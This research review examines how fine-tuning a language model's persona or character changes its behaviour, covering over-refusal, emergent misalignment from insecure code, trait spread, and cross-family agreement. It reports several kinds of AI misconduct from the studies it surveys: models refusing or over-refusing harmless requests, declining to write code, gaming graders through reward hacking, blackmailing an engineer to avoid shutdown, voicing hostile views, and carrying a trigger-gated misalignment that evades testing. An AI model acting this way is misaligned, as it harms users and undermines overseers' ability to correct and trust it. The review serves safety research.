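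Because the model practiced only disagreeing, it might have learned to refuse requests indiscriminately. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. The original Qwen refused 53% of them, and the character-trained version refused 66%. A version given latent adversarial training on 4,947 harmful prompts refused 99%. Character training therefore led to much less over-refusal than latent adversarial training, but it still raised an already high rate by 13 percentage points.

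It is less clear that better character causes the improvement in safety. Merzouk and colleagues also tried shuffling the answers, reversing them so that the model agreed with the bad statements, and using traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. All of these versions could eventually reach low attack success too, but they lost much more general ability. The low attack success might therefore come partly from the adversarial procedure, or from damage that leaves a model unable to give a useful harmful answer. Training on the relevant traits could reduce attack success without that damage. This fits the benefit of higher agreeableness in *Persona Cartography*, but Merzouk and colleagues did not test whether their models became kinder or more careful in conversation.

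### Why did refusals survive warmth training?

The most obvious explanation is that the training data gave the model practice at declining warmly. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote their training conversations in a warm style, and the assistant declined something in about a sixth of them.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, got less consistent results with similar warm rewrites. They say their source conversations contained no explicit refusals. After warm training, the share of harmful requests that got past refusals rose from 38% to 52% in SmolLM3 3B and from 40% to 49% in Qwen2.5 7B, but fell from 61% to 36% in Mistral 7B and from 96% to 56% in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had refused almost nothing before the training, so its share had little room to rise. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of emotional conversations, raised Qwen's share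 more, from 40% to 75%.

The missing refusals may not be the only cause. Cheung and Yang also used a learning rate 20 times the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for open-weight models, and they trained for up to five epochs instead of two. Repeating Ibrahim and colleagues' training with the same settings but no refusals in the data would isolate the effect of removing refusals.

Cheung and Yang's scoring is another problem. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of about 30 phrases such as "I cannot", but training a model's tone changes the words it uses to refuse. A warm model might refuse with "I care about you too much to help with this", which could count as harmful. It might also write "I'm sorry you're having such a hard time" and then help, which would count as a refusal. Ibrahim and colleagues used an LLM judge, which is less likely to make these mistakes.

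Cheung and Yang reduced the harm by rewriting the users' messages to be less agreeable and the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. All four models complied with fewer harmful requests than after ordinary warm training. This is consistent with *Persona Cartography*, where low agreeableness in the assistant increased harmful compliance, because Cheung and Yang made the users less agreeable instead.

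AdvBench may also have missed some changes in how Ibrahim and colleagues' models refuse requests. Its requests are openly harmful and make no emotional appeals, so a warm model could refuse them and still give in to a user who says that a refusal would be a betrayal. Both warm Llama models also declined far fewer legitimate medical questions than the originals.

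## Does a change of tone or character affect code quality?

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model for tone alone and then tested its code. The closest evidence comes mostly from personas described in a prompt, and their effects depend heavily on the model. One such persona made one model decline to write programs but barely affected another. There is better evidence that changes in coding behavior can affect tone, because fine-tuning some models to write insecure code also made them hostile in ordinary conversation.

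### Four separate scores

Test cases make correctness easy to score, but the score depends on the rule used. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo et al., 2026) counts a program as correct only if it passes every hidden test. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel et al., 2026) uses the fraction of tests passed. A program that passes nine of ten tests scores 0 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second.

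Gupta and colleagues checked security with Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for known dangerous patterns such as weak encryption. It produced only 40 warnings, all of low severity, for about 20,000 programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the programs solved contest puzzles, which rarely involve passwords or databases, so the models had few chances to write a dangerous flaw, and the low count is weak evidence that their code is secure.

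Gupta and colleagues estimated maintainability with an index that combines a program's length, its number of branches and the amount of computation it contains. They also used Pylint, which scores code from 0 to 10 based on its errors and style. Both are rough substitutes for asking a programmer to modify the code.

The last score is willingness, the share of requests for which the model supplies any code. It is easy to overlook because correctness scores usually count a missing program as incorrect. A developer who sees only the correctness score could spend a long time looking for bugs when the model has actually started declining requests.

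### The nearest training experiments

The closest precedent is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It took models already fine-tuned on Python and trained them to be helpful and harmless in conversation, using data with almost no code. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, the resulting models did no better than the original models did with a suitable prompt. However, helpfulness is a much broader target than tone, and the experiment did not include a model trained on the same conversations written in a different tone.

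*More Than Just Style* (2026) is closer to the question of tone and character but reports no code test. It trained two personality variants of each of four small Llama and Qwen models, then tested them on science questions, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Of the 24 changes in accuracy, 22 were smaller than 1.2 percentage points. This makes it less likely that personality training causes a general collapse in ability, but a model can still write worse code without getting worse at arithmetic.

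Any direct test would need a matched control, because ordinary fine-tuning raises some code scores and lowers others. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), instruction tuning raised a model's score on completing Python classes from 35.85 to as much as 59.59, but tended to lower its scores on filling gaps in code and on more realistic completion tasks.

The missing experiment is to run warm and cold versions of the same models on programming tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues already have these models, so it would require no new training.

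### The librarian and the engineers

In July 2026, Salomon and colleagues at Bluebear Security ran a preregistered experiment, setting their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks, with either a neutral system prompt or one of three biographies. Two biographies described software engineers, one thorough and one minimalist, and the third described a research librarian. Each model attempted each task five times under each prompt, for 480 answers in all.

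The table gives the average fraction of tests passed and the change in the length of the answer.

| Persona | Opus, correctness | Opus, length | GPT-5.5, correctness | GPT-5.5, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | | 0.97 | |
| Thorough engineer | 0.87 | +16% | 0.96 | −3% |
| Minimalist engineer | 0.90 | −30% | 0.96 | −25% |
| Librarian | 0.67 | −20% | 0.95 | −9% |

The librarian's biography gave no instructions about programming, but 55 of Opus's 60 answers as the librarian included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and 12 contained no code and scored zero. The other 48 must have averaged about 0.84, so roughly two-thirds of the fall from 0.92 came from missing programs and the rest from worse ones. The programs Opus wrote as the librarian were nearly as correct as those it wrote as the thorough engineer. GPT-5.5 never added a disclaimer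 or declined to write code.

Some caution is needed because Salomon and colleagues included the librarian as a control for prompt length and decided to count disclaimers only after noticing them. The difference between the two models' changes in correctness was statistically significant in the planned analysis, but not in a later analysis that accounted for the similarity between answers to the same task (p = 0.116). With only twelve tasks, a few unusual ones could strongly affect the result. The test also couldn't have detected much improvement, because both models already had nearly perfect scores.

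The models wrote shorter code as the minimalist, but his biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates'. They may have been following that hint instead of inferring how such a person would program.

An earlier paper, *Personality-Guided Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2024), prompted models with Myers-Briggs personality types and found higher pass rates in 23 of 28 combinations of model and test set. Those models were older and had more room to improve, which may partly explain the difference from later results.

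### Describing the user instead of the model

Gupta and colleagues (September 2026) varied the description of the user, not the model's own character. Their 18 user personas combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B each attempted 1,055 contest problems with every persona and with a neutral prompt.

Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and 1.5 percentage points less on average with the personas. All 18 personas scored below neutral, but they were all compared with the same neutral run, so if that run was a little lucky, every persona would look worse than it is. Only one persona, a junior non-binary developer from India, had a drop (3.6 points) that was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

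GPT-OSS improved instead, from 36.7% with the neutral prompt to an average of 41.2% with the personas, and every persona's gain was significant. However, many of its answers were cut off by the length limit. This happened to 275 answers with the neutral prompt and an average of about 203 per persona. The published percentages are consistent with counting these answers as failures. Among finished answers, accuracy works out to about 50% with the neutral prompt and 51% with the personas, though this comparison is rough because most of the unfinished answers were to hard problems. Still, the personas may have helped GPT-OSS finish within the limit more than they improved its programming.

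The maintainability index of Gemini's code fell with every persona, from 75.6 to between 65.8 and 73.5, and fell most for junior developers. The paper's detailed results class two of these drops as large and most of those for junior developers as medium, although its abstract calls the effects negligible. Gemini often wrote text in the user's native language, and Gupta and colleagues note that such text could lower the index by adding lines. Gemini's Pylint scores improved slightly. GPT-OSS showed no significant change in either score.

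### What a prompt can show about training

A prompt experiment can show that a model links a certain identity with a certain way of programming. Opus evidently links being a librarian with not writing software. Fine-tuning could strengthen that link, or break it if the training examples showed a librarian who programs willingly. The result is also stronger evidence about occupations than about tone, because a model told to be "warm" or "blunt" has no obvious reason to decline a programming task.

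The size of a prompt's effect does not reliably predict the effect of training. In *More Than Just Style*, personality prompts lowered the smallest Llama model's accuracy on science questions by 3.7 and 5.7 points, while training it on the same two personalities lowered it by less than one point. Prompting and training can also have opposite effects, as with Ibrahim and colleagues' Llama 70B, which became more accurate on plain questions with a warm prompt and less accurate after warm training.

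### Training on insecure code

Researchers have also tested the reverse, whether changing how a model writes code changes its character. In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. According to Nature Asia's summary, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

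The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose after seeing which ones produced interesting behavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on the same researchers' 48 preregistered questions. That is still well above zero, but it is a better estimate of how often the model would misbehave on questions that weren't chosen for the behavior they produced.

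Betley and colleagues trained one control model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither showed the effect. The secure control makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on code alone causes the effect, but the comparison is imperfect because the secure data shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure data, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The educational control is more revealing because it keeps the insecure code but has the user ask for it, so the model deceives no one by writing it.

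OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) found the same kind of change in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when it was rewarded for writing vulnerable code. The paper also found that the change is easy to reverse. Further training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code to 0%.

### Which models are susceptible?

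*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the training on four large models. The table shows an LLM judge's alignment scores for their answers to the eight original questions, with 100 being the best score.

| Model | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
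| Qwen3.5 397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

All four models had lower alignment scores after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. None had a statistically detectable loss on a small sample of MMLU questions, so a general loss of knowledge doesn't explain the change. The GPT results are easier to interpret than the Qwen results because training on secure code also lowered both Qwen models' alignment scores, and it cut the coherence of Qwen3's answers from 99 to 46 out of 100. Part of the Qwen decline therefore came from the training procedure.

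Smaller models are often unaffected. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds, and had each model complete 240 neutral sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code and with an armed threat after training on insecure code.

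Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3 235B were clearly more misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code with both random seeds. Three other models showed the effect with one seed but not the other, so a single training run could have led to either conclusion. Across these models and GPT-4o, the effect tended to be stronger in larger models (r = 0.67), but this correlation came mostly from the models with about 200 billion parameters or more.

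The models usually learned to write insecure code before their answers to unrelated prompts changed. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the broader change while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore attribute the effect to overtraining.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among eight models, but none had more than about 70 billion weights, so the two results are compatible. They also averaged over 13 harmful datasets, most of them unrelated to code. The most susceptible model was Ministral 3 14B, although it also lost 6.7 points of general ability. The least susceptible, Qwen3.8 27B, hardly changed, perhaps because its unusual architecture meant that the adapter could not modify large parts of the network.

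The result for insecure code shows the risk of relying on a single score. The misalignment rate on the original eight questions, averaged over the eight models, was 0.00. But on a separate test of discrimination, the models' rate of discriminatory answers rose 18% of the way from its original level to the maximum possible. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the exact size of that shift is uncertain.

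### Training on gamed tasks

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, tested whether training data can change a model's character without the potential for harm that insecure code has. The tasks in the examples were harmless, but the responses showed reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing it well. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this training also produced broader misalignment. The effect was stronger in larger models, and weak or absent in Qwen3 8B and 32B.

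This matters for developers who train models on programming tasks and reward them for passing tests. A program can pass every test by recognizing the inputs and returning the expected outputs, without solving the problem. If training rewards many such programs, the model's correctness score can rise while the model learns a habit of cheating that also affects its behavior outside programming.

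## How far does a trained trait spread beyond its training topic or setting?

A trained trait often spreads well beyond its training topic, by a fairly predictable amount. In experiments with five open-weight models, the rate of unsafe advice on one topic predicted the rate on another with a typical error of about ten percentage points. Spread between settings, such as from one system prompt to another, is harder to predict. OpenAI's goblins are an example of spread between settings.

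### Unsafe advice and sycophancy

In November 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues reported experiments in which they trained language models either to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic. They used Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has a different internal design from the other four.

The unsafe examples were about medicine or extreme sports. In one, the assistant tells a beginning skateboarder to start with flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The sycophantic examples were about law or medicine. In these, the assistant warmly agrees with a user's bad idea, such as sending a competitor all of a company's confidential information.

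The researchers then tested the models on topics that were not in the training data. For unsafe advice, these included cooking, household repairs, cybersecurity and social problems, and for sycophancy, they included finance, security and sports. An LLM judge decided whether each answer showed the trait.

They trained each model many times with different settings. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, ranged from 0.00000001 to 0.01. Some of the resulting models learned almost nothing, while others gave unsafe advice on nearly every question.

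### The probit line

A graph of one topic's rate against another's tends to bend near the ends, because neither rate can go below 0% or above 100%. The probit transform straightens the graph by replacing each percentage with the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the curve's area to its left. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. Differences near the ends of the scale count for more, so going from 89% to 99% raises the probit by 1.1, while going from 50% to 60% raises it by only 0.25.

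After this change of scale, the results fell close to a straight line:

$$\text{probit}(\text{out-of-domain rate}) = a + b \cdot \text{probit}(\text{in-domain rate})$$

The in-domain rate is the share of answers that show the trait on the training topic, and the out-of-domain rate is the share on another topic. The slope b determines how fast the out-of-domain rate rises with the in-domain rate, and a sets the height of the line.

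The table shows what the equation predicts for three slopes if a is zero, a value chosen only for illustration.

| In-domain rate | Probit | Elsewhere, b = 1 | Elsewhere, b = 0.63 | Elsewhere, b = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 16% | 26% | 36% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 84% | 1 | 84% | 74% | 64% |
| 98% | 2 | 98% | 90% | 77% |

The slopes 0.63 and 0.37 were measured in models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on household repairs. Training only the first three layers of each network gave 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. The flatter line means less spread for a model that has learned the trait well, but in this example it means more spread below 50%. A developer therefore needs the height of the line as well as its slope to judge how much a trait will spread.

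### Does the line work for a new model?

For each pair of topics, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to the results of all five models. In the 14 pairs they show together, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). That is impressive for models from four families, but the wide range of learning rates helped raise R². When some models have learned nothing and others have learned the trait completely, almost any rising relationship will produce a high R².

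A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. The median R² was then 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the fifth model's own average. The typical error was almost the same for both traits despite the difference in R², at 10.1 percentage points for unsafe advice and 9.9 for sycophancy. An error of that size may be acceptable for deciding which models to test first, but it is too large for deciding whether to skip the test, since a predicted rate of 5% could turn out to be 15%.

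Some predictions failed badly. In the worst case, the line fitted to the other four models had an R² of −6.81 for OLMo 3, trained on sports and tested on cooking. That score exaggerates the problem. The typical error was 14.3 points, but OLMo's cooking rate barely changed between training runs, so its average would have been a more accurate guess than the line. OLMo's slope from sports to medicine is a more serious exception. It was only 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models, so a developer who relied on those models would have expected the training to affect OLMo's medical advice much more than it did.

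How the answers are judged also affects the results. The researchers rescored 547,156 answers with the stricter rubric from the original work on emergent misalignment, which classed 4.3% of them as unsafe, compared with 25.4% under their own rubric. The results still fell near a line with a similar slope, but the rates differed so much that a line fitted with one rubric can't be used to predict scores from another.

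### Can a developer keep the trait and reduce the spread?

The usual ways of restraining training had little effect on the slope. In Qwen 14B, varying the amount of weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly toward zero at each step, changed the slope by at most 0.13 on any one topic, and so did switching from full training to LoRA adapters.

The likely reason is that these settings mostly control how much the model learns. If the same weight changes produce both the unsafe medical advice and the unsafe repair advice, weakening those changes reduces both. A developer who lowers the learning rate will see less spread, but only because the model has learned less of the trait.

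Training only the last few layers produced a lower slope for unsafe advice than training only the first few. This held in all ten pairs of topics and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

Mukherjee and colleagues also checked this without fitting any lines. They paired models that gave unsafe advice at nearly equal rates in the training domain, one with its first three layers trained and the other with its last three. Training the last layers instead of the first lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points across all pairs, but by a median of 28 points across pairs in which both models gave unsafe advice on at least half of the in-domain questions. About three-quarters of the comparisons came from Qwen 14B, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

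It is unclear why depth matters. When activation steering was used to add a direction for unsafe advice to Qwen 14B, it worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend from early layers to late ones. These results give little support to one possible explanation, that the early layers hold a general tendency toward unsafe advice and the later ones hold habits specific to a topic.

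The rate of sycophancy on other topics was about equal to the rate on the training topic, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that sycophancy spreads so easily that a model responds to new topics as if they had been in the training data. This may be partly because sycophancy examples share the same cue on every topic, a user stating a belief that the assistant then agrees with. Examples of dangerous advice, such as advice about insulin and advice about a table saw, have less in common.

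A developer can't assume that training only the last layers will keep every trait from spreading. The experiments didn't test changes in tone, such as warmth or bluntness, which may behave more like sycophancy than like unsafe advice.

### The goblins

A trait can also spread beyond the system prompt it was trained under. OpenAI gave the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality only under the Nerdy prompt. At first, the resulting habit of mentioning goblins seemed to stay mostly there. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This concentration was evidence against the model having picked up an internet fad, which should have affected all personalities more evenly.

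The reward favored creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI also tracked these words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. As a hypothetical example, if the rate rose from 1% to 5% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.05% without it. Both are fivefold increases, but a test of a few hundred answers could easily miss the second.

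The habit also spread through reused training data. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that an earlier version wrote. Some of the highly rewarded playful answers mentioned goblins, and supervised fine-tuning on such answers teaches the next model to produce more of them. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the data explanation well, but OpenAI did not report training a version without the reused answers, which would show how much they contributed.

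OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction begins, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

Filtering has a fair chance of working on goblins because a word search can find them. Other traits are harder to remove. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They traced both mainly to the teacher model that wrote the fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the trait, but having a different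 teacher answer the same prompts did. Presumably the rest of the data still carried the trait, and the new answers counteracted it.

OpenAI looked for the reward behind the habit only after users had noticed it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This could eventually help developers find such rewards sooner.

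### When does a habit stay with its system prompt?

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why some habits stay with the prompt used in training and others don't. It suggests that a model's default persona, the one it shows without a system prompt, also influences its behavior under every other prompt. On this account, if the training prompt calls up a character close to the default, training changes the default persona and the habit spreads. The change stays mostly with the trained character if that character is very different from the default.

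The October 2026 study tested this on Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained each model to show one of four behaviors, which were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong arithmetic answers, and reward hacking. They trained a separate adapter for each combination of model, behavior, and system prompt, using 15 prompts, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to one about an artificial being made by alchemy, and included the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

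For most behaviors, narrowness was measured as the behavior's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% under the others has a narrowness of 50 points. A prompt's distance from the default persona was measured by running 10,000 web texts through the untrained model, with and without the prompt, and comparing the average activations.

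Habits tended to stay narrower when the training prompt was further from the default. The correlation averaged 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama, but it varied between behaviors. The distance is useful for ranking prompts, but Zhao and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict how far a particular habit will spread.

The researchers also directly reduced the distance between the Nerdy sentence and the default. Before teaching the model to reward hack under that sentence, they used unrelated web text to train it to respond as it would with no system prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero, meaning reward hacking became about as common under other prompts. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the distance themselves and the spread increased.

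Earlier training strongly affected how far the goblin habit spread, which may explain why the goblin results seem to conflict with OpenAI's experience. Under the Nerdy sentence alone, the habit hardly spread, with a narrowness of 61.9 points, but OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training. The next table shows how often a model mentioned goblins, in percent, averaged over three training prompts.

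| Training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| With a system prompt | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Without one, then with one | 72.8 | 68.0 |

The first round of training had already brought the rate to 46.4%, which accounts for much of the 68.0% in the last row. The second round added about 22 points under other prompts, but the same training had almost no effect under those prompts in a fresh model. Once some goblins had entered the model's default behavior, further training under one prompt increased them under other prompts too. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI if reused answers first brought goblins into the default behavior, although its models are far larger and it used reinforcement learning.

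### Penalizing changes to the default persona

If changes to the default persona cause the spread, a developer could try to prevent those changes. Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty that grows as the model's answers without a system prompt move away from the original model's. They tested it by training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which habits normally spread widely. In Qwen, the penalty reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. Results were similar in Llama.

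This is consistent with the finding that weight decay does not change the slope. Weight decay limits all changes to the weights, regardless of their effect, while the new penalty applies to behavior in the setting the developer wants to protect.

The penalty also helped in reinforcement learning, where the researchers gave Qwen programming problems with a flawed grader. After ordinary training, the model cheated on 42% to 55% of problems, depending on the prompt. With the new penalty, it cheated on at most 0.2%. The standard penalty for moving away from the original model, which applies under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but improved programming less. Under that prompt, the original model solved 38.0% of problems, compared with 40.7% after training with the standard penalty and 44.2% with the new one. Each trained result averages only three runs, which varied by several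 points, so the advantage in programming is less certain than the drop in cheating.

Limiting where a trait appears can make it harder to detect. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice with a trigger phrase in the system prompt. With the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to about 60% or more of general questions when the trigger was present, and to less than 5% on average under other prompts. The model would therefore look nearly harmless in a test without the trigger. All these results come from fixed system prompts, and it is unknown whether the same explanation applies to settings that build up over a conversation.

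### Teaching good behavior to spread

Developers want some traits to spread as far as possible. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to make good conduct spread this way. The company had tested its models in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own, and older Claude models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

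To reduce misaligned actions, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers produced new examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

Training on three million tokens of examples less similar to the test produced the same improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. In the smaller dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice in an ordinary chat. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader, automated assessment of misaligned behavior, while training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in held-out audits.

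The quality of the answers accounted for most of the difference. Claude had rewritten the advice to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, so advice on ethical questions was not enough by itself.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

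Mukherjee and colleagues varied the number of examples and how the model learned from them, but used only one kind of example for each trait, so the probit line doesn't show the effect of changing the examples' content. At Anthropic, two datasets with similar effects on the main test had different effects elsewhere. The content of the examples can therefore change how far a trait spreads, even when models seem to have learned the same thing. Earlier training can also change this. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

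In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalization when training on thousands of well-behaved examples barely improved behavior in very similar dilemmas. They succeeded with datasets they had refined over many attempts and tested mainly on older models and a limited set of scenarios. Lindsey describes what often happens but gives no rate, so we can't tell from the remark how many attempts fail or whether newer models are harder to train. The remark is still a reason not to expect good behavior to spread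 just because it did in Anthropic's best experiments.

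## Do the same traits move together in different model families?

Partly. When researchers give several models the same persona training, many side effects go in the same direction, and the largest ones tend to be the same in each model. Their sizes vary a lot, though, and side effects of activation steering agree less well between models. The fine-tuning evidence also comes from very few model families. (A family is a line of models from one developer, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma.)

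### Four levels of agreement

Suppose developers train one model from each of four families to be warm and subtract a matched control from the results. The numbers below are invented and show changes in percentage points.

| | Wrong answers | Agreement with users' mistakes | Over-refusals | Programs that fail tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +6 | +9 | −3 | +3 |
| Model B | +3 | +2 | −4 | +7 |
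| Model C | +2 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Model D | +6 | +8 | −3 | +4 |

Each trait changes in the same direction in all four models, which is the weakest kind of agreement. Model B has little else in common with A, because its main problem is code and A's is sycophancy. Model C's changes rank in the same order as A's but are a third as large. Model D's changes rank in the same order as A's and are nearly the same size.

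A developer can check whether models agree by counting the behaviors that change in the same direction in every model, leaving out changes too close to zero to have a reliable sign. If each direction were decided by a coin toss, two models would agree on about half of the behaviors, and four models would all agree on about one-eighth.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the changes in two families. It replaces each change with its position in the list, and gives 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with A is 0.2 for B and 1 for C. The changes need to keep their signs, because otherwise a behavior that rises by ten points in one family and falls by ten in another would count as a perfect match.

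To compare the sizes of the changes, the developer can plot one model's changes against another's and fit a line. If the sizes match, the line has a slope of about 1 and passes through zero. Plotting C against A gives a slope of one-third. For matching sizes, the points should also lie as close to the line as points from two training runs of the same model would.

The most demanding test, and the most useful one, is to forecast a new family's changes from another family's change matrix. One way to score the forecast is

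$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum y^2}$$

where y is a measured change and ŷ the forecast. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasting no change at all scores 0.

The borrowed matrix also has to predict better than simpler forecasts do. If every kind of persona training lowers the new model's coding score by about five points, the model's own average change predicts the next result well, and data from the other family adds nothing. Changes shared across all persona training can also make two matrices look alike even when the traits aren't linked. Subtracting a matched control's results should remove most of these shared changes. In a large matrix, subtracting each column's average has a similar effect.

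### Why seed noise comes first

Two models can differ by chance even if their families would agree on average. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on ordinary instruction data, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured what share of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised that share in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, after otherwise identical training. If one result had come from Llama and the other from Mistral, a reader could easily have mistaken the gap for a difference between families.

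Seed noise can also be larger than the effect a researcher is looking for. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which measured accuracy rather than traits, two fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model scored about 76 and a third scored 68.7. By the paper's estimate, confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

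Noise affects every level of agreement. Suppose warmth training truly raises sycophancy by 2 points in two families, but results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each run then has about a 25% chance of showing a decrease in sycophancy, so a single run from each family will show changes in opposite directions 38% of the time. The difference between the two families' measured changes will have a standard deviation of 4.2 points with one seed per family and 1.9 with five.

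For correlations, the approximate rule is

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

where R_A and R_B are the correlations between repeated runs of model A and of model B. If both are 0.8, even two families with identical underlying patterns will correlate at only about 0.8. A researcher who doesn't know R can't tell whether an observed correlation of 0.7 is nearly perfect or mediocre.

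### Agreement after fine-tuning

The closest thing to a direct test is *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, October 2026). They wrote tests for 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They then fine-tuned three models on 50 example answers for each trait and scored the resulting models on all 24. They had removed test questions that measured unintended traits, so overlapping tests are a less likely explanation for any links between traits.

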